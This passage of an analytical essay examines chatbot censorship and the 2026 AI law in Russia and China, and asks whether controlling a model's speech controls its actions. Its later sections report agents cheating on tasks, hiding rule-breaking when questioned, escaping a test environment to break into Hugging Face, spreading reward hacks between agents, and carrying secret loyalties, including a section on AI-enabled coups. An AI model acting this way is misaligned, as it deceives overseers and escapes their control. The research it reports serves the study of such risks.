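Official sources did not prevent the mistake either. GigaChat's explanation to The Bell included links to Ruwiki, an encyclopedia that the authorities hope will replace Wikipedia in Russia. The links suggest that the chatbot was looking up sources, and that even an approved encyclopedia could supply material on banned outlets.

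### Bucha in three languages

By January 2026, Alice was answering some of the questions it had avoided in 2024. Ihor Samokhodskyi, the founder of the Ukrainian project Policy Genome, asked Alice and five other chatbots seven questions about the war, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. He chose subjects on which the Kremlin spreads false claims, such as who started the war and whether Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre.

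Alice endorsed the Kremlin's version in 86% of its answers in Russian but refused 86% of the questions in English, Samokhodskyi reports in *I tested Russia's AI*. It told Russian speakers that Ukraine had started the war with Western backing and that the Bucha massacre was staged. In Ukrainian, it mostly either refused to answer or repeated Kremlin claims, according to Nilsson-Julien's Euronews article *Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026).

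The 86% figure represents six of seven questions. Even if the seven were a random sample of questions about the war, the true rate could be anywhere between about 42% and nearly 100%. Samokhodskyi instead picked subjects with a known propaganda line, so the result applies to those subjects and not to Alice's answers in general.

Samokhodskyi also made a screen recording of Alice's English answer about Bucha. The chatbot first wrote that Russian forces were responsible, then replaced the text with a refusal seconds later. He concludes that Alice "knows the truth" and that someone programmed the system to hide it. He describes his method more cautiously in *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, writing that the aim is "not to prove intent or infer causality".

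The recording is strong evidence of an output filter like DeepSeek's. As with DeepSeek, the deleted text need not be a hidden belief, since Alice called the massacre staged when answering in Russian. Alice's English answers probably draw heavily on foreign text. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) quotes Yandex's documentation as saying that training of the Alice model started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba, a Chinese company, had little reason to train Qwen to give the Kremlin's account of Bucha.

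Russian web text explains part of the difference between the languages. DeepSeek, which Moscow does not regulate, also adopted Kremlin wording in Russian, for example by calling the invasion a "special military operation". But it did so in only two of its seven Russian answers (29%), compared with six for Alice. Alice's four extra answers more likely come from something Yandex did in training, in choosing search results or in hidden instructions.

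Alice had gone from silence to the official answer in less than two years, at least on Bucha. Respublica reports that it did not refuse any of the seven questions in Russian. Threats from officials could have caused this by making silence riskier. But the new owners may have had different priorities, or a better model may have made the official answer less risky to attempt. Yandex has not said which it was. According to Respublica, a state academy later ranked Alice first among chatbots for agreement with Russia's "national values".

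### What remained of the AI law

While companies were adjusting their chatbots, the government was writing Russia's first law specifically on AI. The Ministry of Digital Development published a draft in March 2026 that included a register of "trusted" models, labels on AI-generated content and liability for deepfakes, according to www1.ru's *The Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law* (2026). The law firm KKMP lists seven principles behind the draft, including respect for human autonomy and for "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

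The drafters soon removed most of the strict provisions. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they dropped the ban on cross-border AI services and the rules on trusted models, liability and copyright in AI-made works. A presidential council on civil law had objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code. Labelling became optional. By June, the drafters had left several of the hardest questions to later regulations, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026).

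The lower house of parliament passed the shortened, 13-article law on 8 July, and Putin signed it that month. It took effect as Federal Law No. 243-FZ on 1 September 2026, but many of its main provisions start on 1 March 2027. It covers large foundation models, meaning general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters. YandexGPT and GigaChat meet that definition, as do ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

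The law creates two privileged categories, "sovereign" and "national". Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) sets out the differences.

| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A Russian company carries out every stage | A Russian company determines the essential characteristics |
| Foreign components | Not allowed | Allowed under an open-source licence |
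| Training | The company must be able to reproduce the whole process | No such requirement |

In both cases, the developer must be under Russian control, and the model must process requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. The model must also pass a check for compliance with Russian law and traditional values.

Article 4 makes respect for those values a general principle, according to the Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence*, but only developers who want one of the two titles have to submit to the check. A Russian company may offer a model without either title, whereas in China a chatbot needs approval before it can serve the public at all. Foreign models also remain legal in Russia, according to *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026).

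The pressure to comply comes from the advantages the titles bring. Developers who hold one can get state support and access to government data for training. They may also use protected works without the owner's consent if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is freely accessible. More importantly, the government can decide where organisations may use only sovereign or national models, starting with sensitive areas such as state information systems. Systems running on other models by 1 March 2027 have until 1 September 2032 to switch if they keep their data in Russia. sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) notes that the authorities have not yet set penalties.

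Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that the aim was "to give Russian AI its own color", according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). But tests by Novaya Gazeta Europe, summarised by bne IntelliNews, found that the main Russian models other than GigaChat were built on Qwen, a Chinese model. A model that starts from Qwen's weights can't be classed as sovereign, because a Russian company did not carry out every stage of its development, but it can be classed as national, which suits Yandex well.

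Few companies could build a sovereign model. Sanctions cut Russia off from the best chips, and an anonymous expert told Dobrynin that Sber had gathered about 9,000 graphics processors since February 2022. Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 in 2024 alone. Many specialists have left, including much of the team behind Kandinsky, the text-to-image program Sber launched in 2022. Natalya Kasperskaya, head of the software company InfoWatch, argues that the law will cement the monopoly of Sberbank and Yandex.

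This affects how much political control is possible, because a company that starts from Qwen did not choose the pretraining text and has to add Russian values through later training and filters. Putin seems to want more than that. On 26 November 2026, he warned that a model trained on foreign values "imperceptibly" suggests them to millions of people, and he urged scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material for training, according to Kommersant's *Путин: нельзя допустить использования ИИ против России* (2026).

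### How Russia plans to test for values

The rules for the values check are still drafts and changed considerably during 2026. The version under discussion in August would have allowed several accredited laboratories to do the testing, according to SecurityLab's *Российским ИИ-моделям придется пройти тест на традиционные ценности ради господдержки* (2026), which cites the business newspaper Vedomosti. The developer would first test its own model and describe its filters. A laboratory would then check the results and try to trick the model into breaking its restrictions.

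The drafts the ministry published in November name only one tester, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The federal budget would pay for its work. Developers would have to disclose the model's architecture and number of parameters and give the institute unlimited access through a developer interface, according to TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026).

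If the institute's report is favourable, the developer applies to the ministry, which checks the documents and asks the security agencies for their agreement. A government commission makes the final decision, and the ministry adds the model to a public register. Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026) describes these steps and says the rules should take effect on 1 March 2027.

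The institute would give the model test tasks and compare its answers with reference material, partly using other AI models as judges. The values come from Presidential Decree No. 809 and include patriotism, justice and historical memory. According to SecurityLab, the main unsolved problem is turning such ideas into measurable criteria. People can disagree about whether an answer shows enough historical memory, and an AI judge could only apply whatever view its makers had given it.

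The draft also calls for the institute to publish the test tasks and update them no more than once a year. Publishing them lets outsiders see what the state considers a correct answer, which Yandex could not see in 2024. It also lets developers train their models on the questions before the test, which is a weakness of China's tests too. Experts quoted by Vedomosti wanted rules for retesting a model after each update.

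How the institute scores refusals matters a lot for Yandex. The August version included attempts to break a model's restrictions, and a model that stays silent under pressure does well on those. The same model could do badly when its responses are compared with reference answers, because declining to say who Donbas belongs to does not match a reference answer that says it is Russian.

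## Whether control over what a chatbot says means control over what an AI system does

Russia's planned values test compares a model's answers with reference answers, so officials must be able to write down in advance what the model should say. The argument that loyal AI is hard to build starts from doubts that they can. Users can ask any number of questions, and a test covers only a few. Models also learn from text that includes dissent. The official line changes, and parts of it contradict each other.

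### An official line that contradicts itself

Contradictions in official ideology can lead a model to depart from the official line. Maoist websites, for example, operate inside China's internet controls, but Eric Liu told VOA that a model trained on them would give "outrageously wrong answers compared to the official narratives". The party still makes students take classes on Mao Zedong Thought. Editors at a party newspaper know they may praise Mao's revolution but not use it to condemn Deng's market reforms. A model trained mostly on Maoist essays will tend to reproduce both the praise and the condemnation.

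Deleting text before training would not solve this. Robert Scoble, a technology blogger, told VOA that China would remove certain content, such as material on the Tiananmen massacre. That can work for an event that officials want no one to mention. But a chatbot has to discuss Deng's reforms, and Maoist critics attack those reforms in the party's own vocabulary, so a filter would have trouble separating their essays from approved ones.

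The official line can also change almost overnight. For nearly three years, Chinese officials enforced strict COVID lockdowns, which state media presented as a "people's war". On 7 December 2022, after nationwide protests, the government eased the rules more than it ever had before, and senior officials began to stress that the virus had weakened, as Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) recount in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. A chatbot trained on official statements from that November would have kept defending the lockdowns. A company could correct this fairly quickly by adding a hidden instruction or having the chatbot search the web, but it couldn't correct copies that others had downloaded.

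These difficulties cause errors, but Chinese models still avoid or repeat the official line on most sensitive questions in several of the researchers' tests.

### Censorship software trained on too little dissent

*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes a problem that affects both chatbots and the software that censors them. A government needs examples of forbidden posts to train software to find them, but examples are scarce because people who fear punishment keep quiet or use coded language. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang argues that more repression leaves less information in the data, which limits how useful AI can be to the government.

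In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) describes a test by Yang, who obtained a Chinese social media company's model for rating the political sensitivity of posts and applied it to 10 million Weibo posts. In simulations, adding more posts of the same kind hardly improved the model's accuracy, because the new posts had the same gaps. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where Chinese censors could not delete anything, improved it significantly.

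Censors can therefore learn from foreign platforms what their own citizens are afraid to write. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026), an activist and former legislator from Hong Kong, is less sure how much this helps. He points out that people on Weibo use puns and code words that may not appear on foreign platforms, and he cites studies in which foreign data did not make up for the bias in Chinese data. Both may be right, since foreign data could help significantly and still leave a large gap.

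According to *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024), state-controlled text reaches foreign models partly because more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China. Baidu Baike, a government-backed online encyclopedia, has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in Chinese-language Wikipedia. In June 2024, VOA asked Google's Gemini dozens of questions in Mandarin. Gemini did not answer questions about rights abuses in Xinjiang or protests against COVID policy, but it repeated Beijing's positions on problems in the United States and Taiwan. Chinese training text may explain the slant, though Google might have restricted some of the subjects itself.

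Margaret Roberts, Yang's co-author, said in Truex's interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that the shortage of examples matters most in a crisis, when people suddenly write what they had kept to themselves and the software may fail to censor the new posts. Law similarly argues that AI cannot censor ideas that were not in its training data. In the 2022 protests against lockdowns, people held up blank sheets of paper, which had no text for a filter to detect.

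Yet one of Law's own examples suggests that censors can cope with surprises. In September 2025, a live broadcast picked up Xi and Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Nobody could have trained a filter on that conversation in advance, but discussion of it soon disappeared from Chinese platforms. One WeChat user's joke about "immortality" vanished from his phone and never reached his colleague, probably because someone had added the word to a list. Law accepts that human reviewers still make the final decisions in unclear cases. As long as they do, the data problem makes censorship slower and more expensive, but the government can still censor.

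### Rulers misled by their own information

Gaps in the data can also mislead the government itself. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that AI can undermine autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies", a passage quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*. By contrast, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI could turn the concentration of information, once a weakness of dictatorships, into an advantage.

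Farrell's later essay explains that officials distort the figures their careers depend on, and software trained on those figures repeats the distortion. A country without open criticism has few ways to discover the mistake. Suppose local officials hide complaints about a polluted river. Software trained on their reports rates the province as calm, so the central government sends no inspectors. The next year's reports are just as false, and they are added to the training data.

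Farrell calls the arguments of the 2022 essay "plausibility claims". Yang's experiment supports the claim about gaps in the data, but it did not test whether rulers act on the resulting mistakes. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a theoretical paper on autocracy, describes how rulers might act on mistakes even without AI. It argues that repression gives a dictator more to lose in the future, so the dictator chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones and makes more bad decisions. A government that chooses an AI adviser for its correct politics could make more bad decisions for the same reason.

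Governments can avoid some of this. China's rules let institutions use an uncensored model internally, and Farrell mentions that authoritarian governments run opinion polls whose results only officials see. An uncensored model could give an official an accurate account of Tiananmen, but not of current opinions that citizens have never written down.

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach" because even accurate software would mostly flag people who pose no threat. If software with 99% accuracy scanned a million people, of whom 100 were a real threat to the government, it would find 99 of them but also wrongly flag 9,999 others (1% of 999,900). Only about one in a hundred of the people it flagged would be a threat.

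That is true of perfection, but the share of correct names on the list rises quickly with accuracy. At 99.99% accuracy, the software would wrongly flag about 100 people, and half the names on the list would be correct. Jennifer Pan, whose study with Xu counted chatbots' refusals, told Truex that Chinese officials will accept many false alarms to avoid missing anyone.

### Why leaks may not matter

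An authoritarian government may not need near-perfect control. In her book *Censored* (2018), Roberts argues that Chinese censorship works mainly by making information harder to get. Determined people can get around the blocks on foreign websites, but this takes time and some skill, and most people don't bother. The government also floods the internet with distracting material. By this standard, a censor succeeds if few people read forbidden facts, even though anyone could find them.

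Roberts applied the same reasoning to chatbots in Truex's interview. People who are good with technology can find other tools, but most people in China will use DeepSeek. She compared today's few leading models to the few television channels of an earlier era, which governments could easily influence.

A chatbot that usually refuses makes an answer harder to get in much the same way. China's pass mark is refusing a forbidden question 95% of the time. At that rate, a user would need 20 attempts on average to get one answer, assuming the attempts are independent, and most people would give up well before that.

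When a forbidden answer gets through, it usually reaches only the person who asked for it. That person does not learn from it how many others are angry or where to meet them. China's testing standard also allows some forbidden answers.

History also supports this view. A commenter on Farrell's essay pointed out that the Communist Party has governed China since 1949 without especially reliable data on what people think. It relied on reports from local officials and informants, and it survived the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution. The commenter attributed its survival partly to a loyal elite and the party's close ties to the army, neither of which depends on what a chatbot says.

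Officials sometimes treat a few bad answers as harmful, as Medvedev's threat against Yandex's managers shows. But this fits Roberts's theory, because fear of punishment makes companies careful and keeps leaks rare.

The theory faces a greater difficulty when a chatbot's controls fail, because users can then get forbidden information with very little effort. A user needed only one question to get DeepSeek's long analysis of Taiwan's status, which the app then deleted. Finding and reading several blocked websites would have taken much more effort. A government can tolerate occasional leaks in ordinary times, but they would no longer be rare if many people asked the same question during a crisis before the filter was updated.

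### What an answer shows about behaviour

The dispute over leaks concerns what people read. Loyalty in action becomes the issue once an AI system can run software or send orders.

A chatbot saying something forbidden is weak evidence that it is disloyal. BabyQ said "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party, but the program had no goal that this answer served, and it would have gone on answering questions about other topics, such as the weather, as usual.

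Reciting doctrine is equally poor evidence that a model is loyal. Alice's answers about the Bucha massacre would not help a general decide whether to let the same model control drones. Even whether a model repeats the official line can depend on the setting, as it did when Ozerov ran Chinese models inside software for coding agents.

The audits of Chinese and Russian chatbots graded written replies, so they leave open whether an AI system would obey orders when it takes actions. To test that, researchers would have to give a system an order, the means to disobey it and a reason to do so, such as a conflicting order, and repeat the test many times.

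A system that follows instructions can also be misused by the officials who control it. During the pandemic, China's Health Code software gave people a green, yellow or red status, which could determine whether they could travel or even leave home. In 2022, after a scandal at rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. The software did as it was instructed, but according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the episode damaged the legitimacy of the whole system.

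### How often agents cheat

Rulers have a reason to want AI agents in place of officials, because officials have interests of their own. Roberts told Truex that a government could reduce this problem in surveillance by relying on machines. But tests of today's agents show that they don't always do what the person in charge intended either.

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without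 filing a report.

The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from its test that appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
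| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Open models from two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, were also among the worst. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was one of the four Chinese models that together refused most of Liu and colleagues' requests about political activity in China. A company can evidently train its models to be cautious about politics without making its agents trustworthy at work, although the two tests may have used different versions. Political training probably did not cause the cheating, because models from the American company Nvidia also did badly.

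An agent that cheats is satisfying the measure of success instead of the purpose behind it, not working for the government's enemies. Officials cheat in the same way. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that when leaders demand "stability", local authorities may suppress alerts or leave incidents out of their reports. An agent told to reduce the number of petitions could delete them.

The low rates at the top of the table are good evidence that developers can train agents to follow instructions reliably. But an agent that cheats on 0.8% of tasks would still cheat about 80 times in 10,000. The tasks were also ordinary, so the rates do not show what an agent would do if ordered to fire on a crowd.

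The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its tests of what models can do. In its tests of hacking skills, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most models did not admit wrongdoing when asked afterwards, and CyberScoop reports that fewer than half called the rule-breaking wrong when a user challenged them. An operator who relied on what these models said about their work would have missed much of the cheating.

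InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a security test. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online.

A government that used many AI agents would also have to stop them from copying each other's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with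 a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on new work. When they moved to a different problem with an empty record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record. An operator would therefore need to keep cheats out of the shared record, because marking them unacceptable is not enough.

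### Side effects of narrow training

Training a model to follow a political line may also change its behavior in other areas. Betley and colleagues showed that training a model on something narrow, such as insecure computer code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers, those that conflict with the values the model's developers intended, rose from zero to 40.7%.

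The researchers then tried to repair the model by pushing its internal activity towards honesty while it wrote. Its score on an honesty test, which had fallen from 56.3% to 46.2%, rose to as much as 79.4%. But at least 20.8% of its answers were still misaligned, so making the model more honest than it was originally did not make it safe again.

The effects of narrow training are uneven, and developers may be able to predict some of them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity in response to a question, measured before the narrow training, helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

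Political training may not have such effects. Insecure code and risky financial advice can harm the user, whereas a model that learns to decline questions about Tiananmen may only become more cautious. Training a model to claim, for example, that Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre is closer to training it to lie, because much of its earlier training text contradicts that claim. The experiment with Llama does not settle whether political training has these effects, because it used no political material and graded the model's answers, not its actions. Huawei's exams for R1-Safe would not settle this either, since they measured knowledge and ability.

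InternetUA cites an August 2026 study that is more relevant to what AI systems do. Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

### Grok's unwanted answers

Elon Musk's company xAI had full control over its chatbot Grok in 2025 and could change its training, hidden instructions and filters at any time. Grok still gave answers the company did not want, and it praised Hitler after xAI changed its hidden instructions. This happened in the United States, which is not an authoritarian state, and no regulator required Grok to follow a political line.

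Grok also deferred to its owner in a way that xAI said it had not intended. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper by Kwon and colleagues, mentions a publicly available model (Grok) that systematically consulted one person's views (Musk's) before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI attributed the behaviour to the model's knowledge of its own origins.

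xAI had an interest in calling the behaviour unintended, so its explanation is not conclusive. If it is right, Grok treated Musk's opinions as important without being told to, because it had learned who made it. A state-approved chatbot might similarly look up a president's speeches before answering. That would please officials unless the search turned up a policy the president had since abandoned.

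### Loyalty to one ruler

*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines what could happen if leaders made AI systems reliably loyal. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. AI systems that replaced them and obeyed one person would remove that limit. Forethought wrote that this would require far more advanced AI than existed at the time, and that armies and governments would have to adopt it.

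Such systems would also need a rule for whose orders come first. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which has priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. In China, the party and its leader could give conflicting orders during a struggle for power, and training a model to praise both would not teach it which to obey.

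A ruler would also have to trust whoever trained the system. A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately trained it to serve a particular person or group without disclosing this. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models to favour one politician, and the loyalty appeared in about 70% of the cases where they intended it to.

Kwon and colleagues think this threat is manageable, partly because a secret loyalty serves a specific person or group, which gives defenders something to look for. They also suggest that governance, public scrutiny and market pressure might restrain companies whose AI is openly loyal to someone. Those restraints are much weaker in a country where the government demands the loyalty and controls the press.

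Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the most likely source of secret loyalties, though government officials and foreign adversaries could also introduce them. A Russian ministry that used an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen would have to trust both Alibaba and the Russian company that built the assistant. Forethought advises democracies to buy military AI from several suppliers, and a dictator who fears a coup has the same reason to do so.
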